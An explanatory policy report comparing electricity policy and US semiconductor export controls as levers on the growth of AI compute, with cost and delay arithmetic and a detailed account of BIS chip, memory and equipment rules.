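# Energy policy and semiconductor export controls as levers on the growth of AI capability

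## What AI computing power is made of and where governments can act

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models, or the amount used in doing so. It requires specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and government policy affects both. Export controls are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations, users or uses without a licence. The United States uses them to control who can obtain advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Electricity policy covers permits for power plants and transmission lines, the procedure for connecting to the grid and the terms on which large customers buy power. It largely determines how soon a new data centre can switch on its chips. If a government wants AI to advance faster or slower, at home or abroad, does it gain more by acting on chips or on electricity?

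Elly Rostoum, in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls compute the binding constraint on the most capable AI. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs would help little. She names energy permitting, transmission lines, chip packaging, memory and export controls as the levers that matter. These are reasonable candidates, but she does not rank them, and they are unlikely to all limit compute in the same country in the same year. A teaching calculator from Stanford assumes that usable compute grows only as fast as its most constrained input allows, so finding the limit requires knowing which inputs compute depends on.

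### From the chip factory to the running model

The supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment, above all lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Fabrication plants use this equipment to make AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend series. Nvidia designs its chips but does not fabricate them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced chips behind virtually every frontier model (the most capable models of their day). CEPA reports that the company is spending near the top of a $52–56 billion range on new capacity and warns that supply is still tight.

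Before a fabricated processor is much use for AI, it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Either can run short even when fabrication plants have spare capacity.

Export controls apply at these early stages, to the equipment, the memory and the finished chip, and how soon they take effect depends on the stage. Refusing a shipment of chips reduces the buyer's compute within months, while refusing a lithography machine reduces the number of chips the buyer's own industry can make, possibly for many years. A licence can also carry conditions. Rostoum notes that when the United States considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year, the discussion focused on where the chips would be located, who would operate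 them and what obligations would come with them.

Manufacturers next mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a volume, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large cooling machines outside the building. Building a very large site takes around two years and a few thousand workers.

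The building then needs power, which developers can get from the grid or generate on site. Getting it from the grid requires interconnection, the study, approval and construction needed to join a power plant or a large electricity user to the grid. On-site generation means power plants built at the data centre to serve it directly, usually by burning natural gas. Many developers use both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was planned to start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid as it grew. Electricity policy affects this stage, near the end of the chain, when the chips have already been ordered and often paid for.

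Export controls also affect other countries more directly than energy policy does. An American licensing decision can change what a company in Shenzhen owns, while a permit for an American gas plant changes only what gets built in the United States and affects China indirectly, if at all.

The last step in the chain is running the model, either to train it or to use it. In training, the developer's software adjusts the model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data. A recent frontier training run takes on the order of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation a second. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations, and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own,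 take far more. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and on models they never release. At OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the compute budget for research and development. A policy that affects compute therefore affects research and everyday use as well as large training runs.

AI data centres can be far from their users. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. Developers can therefore build where power is easiest to get, and companies can remotely use chips they do not own, usually by renting them in someone else's data centre. Remote access seriously complicates export controls.

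### Counting chips and power

AI chips vary so much in computing performance that a simple count is misleading. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) with the same performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (8-bit is a low-precision number format common in AI work). It put the cumulative world stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the explorer launched. The stock has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

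The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic but not how quickly memory can supply the data for it. Epoch's own figures show the difference this can make: over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is good enough for comparing national totals, but it can be a very inaccurate measure of how well a particular chip serves users.

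A gigawatt (GW) of electricity is one billion watts, about the average consumption of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that it would take about 30 GW to run every AI chip that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 at full power, close to New York State's peak of 31 GW. That figure is an upper limit, since chips seldom all run at full power at the same time.

The chips themselves would draw well under half of those 30 GW. Epoch AI estimates the overhead from the specifications of a recent Nvidia system. For every 100 watts that GPUs consume at peak operation, the other parts of the same servers, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips, bring the total to 153 watts. Network switches and management computers elsewhere in the hall raise it by a factor of 1.14, to 174 watts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply that by 1.4, so the site has to supply 244 watts,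 of which the GPUs use about 41%. This share varies between sites, and cooling is the most likely cause, because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency.

Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s on about 1.1 GW of power, at a capital cost of $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware does about 40% more work per unit of energy each year. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. That is yearly growth of about 2.3-fold for power and 3.3-fold for compute, and better chips account for the difference. A country confined to older or weaker chips therefore needs more electricity for the same compute.

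Few countries generate enough electricity to host the whole AI industry. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 50% in France and 90% in Britain.

### How compute becomes capability

Developers turn extra compute into better models mainly by training larger models on more data. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* statistically separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, and finds that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability about sixfold each year.

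If the gains from hardware and better algorithms multiply, their combined effect at the frontier is equivalent to increasing training compute about thirtyfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for a little under half of that growth. A limit on compute could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use a large share of the same chips.

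Since September 2024, developers have also used compute to increase capability through reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 series. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which requires more compute for inference. Developers train them with more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software strengthens whatever scored well.

To say how much better models have become, one needs a scale that does not run out. Any single test does: weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one scale by assigning each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then roughly

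score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. Because different models share some tests, a computer can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which makes two models comparable even if they were not run on the same tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task (in human working time) that models could complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

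The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning, according to the trend Epoch AI fitted to releases up to June 2026. At the launch conversion rate, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings of task length. The speed-up is real but may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures. Those three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

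### The worldwide pace, the American pace and the distance to China

Arguments about chips and power often conflate three different outcomes. One is the worldwide pace, meaning how fast the best AI anywhere improves and how fast the compute behind it grows. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

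The American pace is how fast companies in the United States build and improve AI. It is currently close to the worldwide pace, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But some of that compute is outside the United States. Oracle, for example, has a large site on the Indonesian island of Batam, which American grid rules cannot speed up or delay.

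Two measures describe the distance between the United States and China in AI. The compute gap is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which can be counted as chips installed, chips produced or compute accessible, including rented chips. The capability lag is the time one country's best models take to reach the same measured ability as the other's. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the American lead at around tenfold in compute and about seven months in models. The compute figure is round and does not distinguish between the three ways of counting.

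The growth rates above make it plausible that a tenfold advantage in compute corresponds to a lead of only seven months. If the frontier gains a factor of thirty a year from chips and software together, a developer with equally good software and a tenth of the compute is log 10 / log 30 of a year, or about eight months, behind the leader. The close match is partly luck, because national totals differ from the compute in one training run, and Chinese software may be better or worse than American.

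The ECI gives a direct but imprecise estimate of the lag. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, the highest of any Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to 1 September. The first American model to pass that score, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out a little over four months earlier. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which puts the lag between just under three months and just over seven. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many of the leading Chinese ones, tune more heavily for benchmarks. If so, the true lag is longer.

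The same policy can affect the three outcomes differently. An export control that works slows China and widens its gap with the United States, but has little effect on the worldwide pace while the best models are American. If power is what holds builders back, faster grid connections in the United States raise both the American and the worldwide pace, but widen the gap only if China does not speed up too. A government worried about falling behind would therefore want different things from these two policies than one worried that AI is moving too fast.

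## How to compare a limit on chips with a limit on electricity

A chip without power computes nothing, and neither does a powered hall without chips. The compute that a country or company can actually use is therefore roughly

usable compute = performance per chip × min(chips owned, power available ÷ power per chip)

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. Power per chip has to include the overheads for cooling, networking and the rest of the site. With this formula one can work out a policy's leverage, meaning how much a feasible policy change alters compute or AI capability within a stated period.

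Suppose a country's chips each match one H100 and need 1.5 kilowatts, including overheads. (Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle imply nearly 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.) The country has 1.2 GW available, enough to run 800,000 chips. The table shows what happens if it loses a tenth of its chips or a tenth of its power.

| Chips owned | Running at first | Running after losing 10% of chips | Running after losing 10% of power |
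|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 720,000 |
| 600,000 | 600,000 | 540,000 | 600,000 |

If the country has a million chips but only enough power for 800,000, an export control that kept out 100,000 would not reduce the number it can run. If it has 600,000 chips, it has spare power, so neither losing some of that spare power nor building a new power station would change how many chips it can run.

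The effect also depends on the size of the policy. If the country with a million chips lost 30% of them, the first 200,000 would come from the unplugged stock and only the last 100,000 from the chips in use, reducing those by 12.5%. A mild control can therefore have no visible effect while a slightly stricter one has a large effect, so it is risky to judge a strict control by the results of a mild one.

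Export controls can also lower the quality of the chips a country gets. When power is the limit, usable compute equals power multiplied by performance per watt. If the country had to use chips that needed 3 kilowatts to match one H100, its 1.2 GW could run the equivalent of only 400,000 H100s, however many chips it owned. Limiting chip quality therefore reduces compute whether chips or power are short, while limiting quantity reduces it only when chips are short.

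The formula applies to amounts, but the Stanford calculator takes the minimum of growth rates. With its default settings, energy grows slowest, at 15% a year, so total compute also grows at 15%. However, a slow-growing input doesn't limit compute as long as there is plenty of it, and actual compute has been growing far faster than 15%.

Real countries also have many sites, some short of power and others short of chips. If half the running chips are at each kind of site, a 10% loss of either input reduces compute by about 5%, at least until owners move chips to sites with spare power.

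### Dear electricity and late electricity

Many energy policies change the price of electricity without changing the quantity available. How much the price change matters depends on a data centre's other costs.

Estimates for building a 1 GW site run from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because analysts define the gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land. The figure is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt drawn by the whole site. The broker Bernstein's range in October 2026 was $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system at the top, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects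 a Vera Rubin site to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Roughly two-thirds of that is for up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Nvidia's own figure in 2025 was $50–60 billion, though Bernstein thought the company was looking ahead to later chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

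To compare these sums with an electricity bill, one has to spread them over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI has done this for a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment and arrives at $8.5 billion a year. The site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71% of capacity on average and uses another 14% for overheads, so a year's electricity costs

1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kilowatt-hour ≈ $0.59 billion

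Power makes up 7% of the total cost. Servers make up 60%, or $5.1 billion, according to the breakdown of Epoch's model in theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*. Servers therefore cost nearly nine times as much as power. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives a similar ratio, with chips costing roughly ten times as much as power.

Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost from $8.5 billion to about $9.7 billion a year, or by 14%. A company with a fixed yearly budget could then afford about 12% less compute. A 23% rise in the price of servers would have the same effect.

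These results depend on the assumed power bill and the life of the computing equipment. Foxconn estimates a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion, which would imply nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site drawing a full gigawatt all year. With that bill in Epoch's model, tripling the power price adds 28% to the total yearly cost. Equipment life matters more. Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. That $6 billion difference is five times the effect of tripling the power price under Epoch's own estimate of the power bill.

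theCUBE Research calls this sort of arithmetic a trap, because an owner can plan for chips to lose value but cannot control what the grid charges. Its best example is PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, which holds auctions to pay power plants for being available at times of peak demand. Between one auction and the next, the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. That is more than a ninefold jump, but for a 1 GW site it comes to about $88 million a year, or 1% of Epoch's total.

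theCUBE Research also points out that electricity is a large share of running costs once the owner has paid for the chips, about 30% on one estimate and much more on others. This matters for old chips, which an owner may retire early if power becomes dear. For new ones it makes switching off less likely: the owner has already spent the money, and the chips are worth running as long as their output is worth more than the electricity they use.

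If the price stays the same but the power arrives a year late, with the servers already installed, the owner saves $0.6 billion on electricity but gets nothing from equipment that costs $5.1 billion a year. The loss is more than four times the added cost of tripling the power price, and it would be around $9 billion if the chips lasted three years.

Estimating the loss from the chips' resale value gives a similar answer. Epoch AI found that leading chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a developer could match $30 billion of today's chips for about $23 billion a year later. Chips stored for that year would lose about $7 billion in value. Scarcity can interrupt this decline, and Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* that strong demand was pushing up the prices of existing GPUs. Even if the stored chips kept their value, their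 owner would have lost a year of use. A developer that has not yet ordered chips is in a better position because it can wait and buy newer ones.

Because chips cost so much more than power, a higher electricity price adds little to a site's total cost, but a delay in getting power leaves the chips, the site's largest expense, idle. If a site's output is worth at least the $8.5 billion a year that the site costs, the owner would do better to pay ten times the normal price for electricity than to leave the servers off.

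Developers therefore try to pay more to avoid delays, for example by generating power on site. Rabobank figures cited by theCUBE Research put the cost of on-site gas power 17–24% above that of grid power in the fifth year of operation. Electricity is 7% of total costs, so that premium raises the yearly bill by less than 2%. This is the core of Epoch AI's argument that power shortages would add months to construction but not years. The argument holds as long as developers can pay to get power sooner. If turbine makers have sold out, or a regulator refuses the permit, developers have to wait no matter how much they are willing to pay. Taxes and tariffs on electricity therefore have little effect on AI growth, while permits and connection rules can have a large one.

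ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* weighs better American chips against cheaper Chinese electricity and concludes that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centres than China can.

### What a fixed supply of power allows

If a government let no new power reach AI data centres, compute could still grow as owners replaced their chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates the yearly efficiency gain at about 40%, and the growth of the record sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* implies almost the same, 43%.

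*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds faster progress. It covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips, on the grounds that rarely used products distort the average. The chips' performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption took about 15 years to double, so performance per watt rose by roughly 55% a year. Performance per dollar rose more slowly, so new chips ease a shortage of power faster than a shortage of money.

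If the energy efficiency of new chips improves by 40% a year and the owner replaces every chip with the newest model each year, a fixed gigawatt supports 2.7 times as much compute after three years and 5.4 times as much after five. If the owner instead starts with all new chips and replaces a fifth of them each year, compute grows by only 8% in the first year and reaches about three times its starting level after five. Either way, the owner needs a steady supply of the latest chips, which an export control can cut off.

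Useful output may grow faster than these figures for raw arithmetic. NVIDIA cites a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which Vera Rubin produced ten times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. That is a seller's figure for one model, DeepSeek-R1, and is unlikely to hold in general. A freeze on power would still be a severe limit, because 1.4-fold growth is far below the recent 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity.

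In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Maryam Khan Cope argues that AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. She calls this Watt's Law and presents it as a rule of thumb, not a law of physics. She would measure efficiency in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per joule. She also argues that power has replaced silicon as the limit on how quickly new compute can start work.

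If "power" means the power that chips are using, Watt's Law is true by definition for compute, because energy used per second multiplied by work done per unit of energy is work done per second. But Cope is writing about available power, for which the law holds only when power is the binding constraint. The imaginary country with 600,000 chips could double its power supply to 2.4 GW and gain no compute.

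The comparison depends on whether power is scarcer than chips. Cope's evidence is mostly company statements, such as a warning to investors by ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability". Epoch AI, however, found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Power may still have been the limit at particular sites or in particular regions, but this finding is hard to reconcile with a general claim that chips are no longer the main constraint.

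Cope's argument about export controls is stronger. She argues that a rival with plenty of electricity can link large numbers of weaker chips, which turns a control from a "hard stop" into a "cost tax". The min formula supports this if the rival can make or buy enough of the weaker chips, because extra power cannot make up for a shortage of them.

Her emphasis on the whole system also corrects a weakness of the formula, which treats every powered chip as fully busy. Chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and they use power while they wait. Better software and networks reduce this waiting, which raises useful compute whether chips or power are scarce.

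### Turning lost compute into lost time

A loss of 12% or 50% of compute is hard to interpret without knowing how fast compute is growing. If it grows by a factor g each year and a policy divides it by a factor r, the country reaches any given level of compute later than it would have, by

delay in years = ln r ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts how many years of normal growth would make up the lost factor. If a policy halves compute that is growing threefold a year, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. Threefold is a reasonable round number. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, though quarterly additions have lately grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold.

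The table gives the delay in months for several losses and growth rates. The compute used to train frontier language models grows at the fivefold rate.

| Compute lost | 2.5-fold growth | 3-fold growth | 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 30 | 25 | 17 |

Tripling the electricity price, which reduced affordable compute by about 12%, causes a delay of less than two months at 2.5-fold or threefold growth. The same loss causes a longer delay when growth is slower. Losing half of the quarterly additions would have caused a delay of 4.6 months at the sixfold growth of 2023, and would cause one of nine months at the current rate.

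The discussion so far assumes a policy that reduces compute once, after which growth continues at its old rate. Refusing a single large shipment of chips has roughly this effect, and so does a longer wait for grid connections. If every new site takes six months longer than before, compute stays six months behind its old path. The delay grows only if the wait keeps getting longer.

Other policies lower the growth rate itself. A country that cannot import lithography machines may be unable to expand chip production as quickly, and a grid may be able to connect only so many gigawatts a year. If annual growth in compute falls from threefold to twofold, then after one year the country has two-thirds of the compute it would otherwise have had and is 4.4 months behind. After three years it has 30% and is 13 months behind, and after five it has 13% and is 22 months behind. This delay is shorter at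 first than the one from halving compute at once, but longer from about the twentieth month on. A total freeze on power that cut annual growth from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold would add 7.6 months of delay every year.

Better algorithms also make models more capable, so a delay in compute can cause a shorter lag in capability. If algorithms and training compute together continue to produce thirtyfold growth a year, halving the training compute sets capability back by ln 2 ÷ ln 30 of a year, or about 2.4 months, rather than the 5.2 months in the table. This estimate is optimistic for the restricted country because it assumes that researchers with half the compute find better algorithms just as fast. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, capability would fall behind by the full 5.2 months. The actual lag is probably between these two figures.

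Developers can also choose which work to cut when compute is short. The final training run takes only part of their compute, so they can protect it by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. A national shortage may therefore appear first as slow or expensive AI services, with no change in the best model's test scores. Efficiency gains also relieve some of that shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

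For these reasons, a capability lag has to be measured from test results. Epoch AI found, for example, that GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That result does not show how much compute Z.ai had.

### Where refused chips and stranded chips go

A policy that reduces one country's compute may not reduce the world's total. When factories sell every chip they can make, a chip barred from one country goes to a customer in another, so the control mainly changes who has the compute. This seems to be the case now. Packaging and memory limited production in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeded supply in November 2026.

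Suppose that factories make a million identical chips in a year, of which 150,000 would have gone to country A and 850,000 to country B. An export control then stops all sales to A, and B buys the whole million. World production has not changed, but B receives 18% more chips than it would have. If B's compute is growing threefold a year and depends on these deliveries, a control meant only to slow A also moves B forward by about 1.8 months.

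Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. R&D World reported that the company forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter after January 2026, assuming no data-centre compute sales to China, and Mujtaba reports that actual revenue was a record $81.6 billion. Nvidia found enough customers elsewhere, although its revenue can't show what China would have bought without the controls. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

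Reallocation is incomplete if the new buyer is short of power. In the example, if B can run only 900,000 chips, the last 100,000 sit idle and the control reduces the compute in use worldwide. Over several years, chip production can also change. Chipmakers may build fewer factories if they lose a large market, or the country under the control may build factories it otherwise would not have. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

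A shortage of electricity also changes where companies install their chips. An American company that cannot get power in Virginia can install its chips in Texas or abroad and use them over a network. A limit on electricity in the United States may therefore reduce the compute located there by much more than the compute available to American companies. It slows those companies only to the extent that sites elsewhere are also full, take longer to build or are off limits for political reasons.

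## How chip export controls work and where they leak

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers American export controls on AI. Its rules determine which sales need a licence and how officials judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review they may approve a sale that meets certain conditions. BIS has mostly widened the range of sales that need a licence since it first restricted AI chips in October 2022, but its policy on granting licences has tightened at some times and loosened at others.

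The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list includes Iran, North Korea, Russia and China, which is by far the largest AI developer among them. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS measures chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

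Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. One H100-equivalent is therefore about 15,800 TPP.

Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The original 2022 rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster, so Nvidia built versions for China with slower links. One of them, the H800, kept all of the H100's processing performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the link-speed test. It also introduced a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 now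 needs a licence if its TPP is 1,600 or more, and a lower band covers chips that are somewhat less dense. Without a density test, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each had a TPP under 4,800 and leave the buyer to combine them. These thresholds are still in force.

Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new limits. The H20 scored about 2,370, or 15% of an H100, but could read from its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3,350. Since memory speed often limits inference, the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 anyway.

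BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000, read memory at under 6,500 gigabytes a second and were already on sale in the United States. The scores below come from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Review of an application to sell to China |
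|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Both limits are just above the MI325X, so BIS seems to have chosen the chips first and the numbers afterwards.

### What happened to the H200 licences

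An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, before going on to China. Sales from other countries, and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, still face a presumption of denial.

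BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 extra applications a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the licence records public in November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The approvals took six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal nearly 6% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's first count of the world stock.

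Far fewer have reached Chinese data centres. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, for approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

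These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the stock in Hong Kong was smaller than reported. Either way, the approvals are a poor measure of China's gain in compute. The case-by-case policy is still in force, but Nvidia's forecast includes no sales under it.

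### Memory, machines and factory services

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can try to make its own, but BIS restricts the inputs it would need. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory. They apply to memory stacks that can deliver more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area, a limit low enough to cover every generation then in production. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory, so the rule affects Huawei, whose output of AI chips is far below Nvidia's. The rules for finished AI chips cover any memory already inside them.

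Controls on chipmaking equipment apply both to listed machines and to certain Chinese factories. BIS lists machines that need a licence for export to anywhere in China. A supplier also needs a licence to send even ordinary American parts to a Chinese plant if it knows that the plant makes advanced memory, or processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). American citizens need permission to work for such plants. The October 2022 rule introduced these controls, BIS widened them in 2023 and 2024, and they remain in force. The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, come only from the Dutch company ASML, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China.

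Chinese firms could also design a chip and pay a foreign factory, or foundry, to make it. The chip thresholds forbid this for powerful chips, but a foundry cannot always tell what a design is for or who ordered it. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries to presume that any processor of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later is a restricted AI chip, unless they can show otherwise.

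There are three ways to do that. The designer can be one that BIS has approved or otherwise recognises as trustworthy. If it isn't, the foundry can package the chip itself and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion), or a packaging company on a BIS list can confirm the same thing. Small design firms without approval have mostly relied on the transistor count.

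BIS also restricts companies by name. Selling a firm on its Entity List practically anything the regulations cover requires a licence, which officials usually refuse. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Each listing names a particular legal entity, so a company can avoid the restrictions by trading through another. In September 2025 BIS extended them to businesses at least half owned by listed firms, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

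The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being on it does not itself block chip sales. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the list, and all four received licences for AI chips.

### Why American rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan, ASML's are in the Netherlands, and many of the servers that reach China pass through Southeast Asia. The United States applies its export rules in these places based on where the goods and the technology behind them originated. An American product remains subject to the rules wherever it goes, so a Malaysian company that resells an American chip to a Chinese buyer may need a US licence. A foreign product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, though for some advanced goods any American content is enough.

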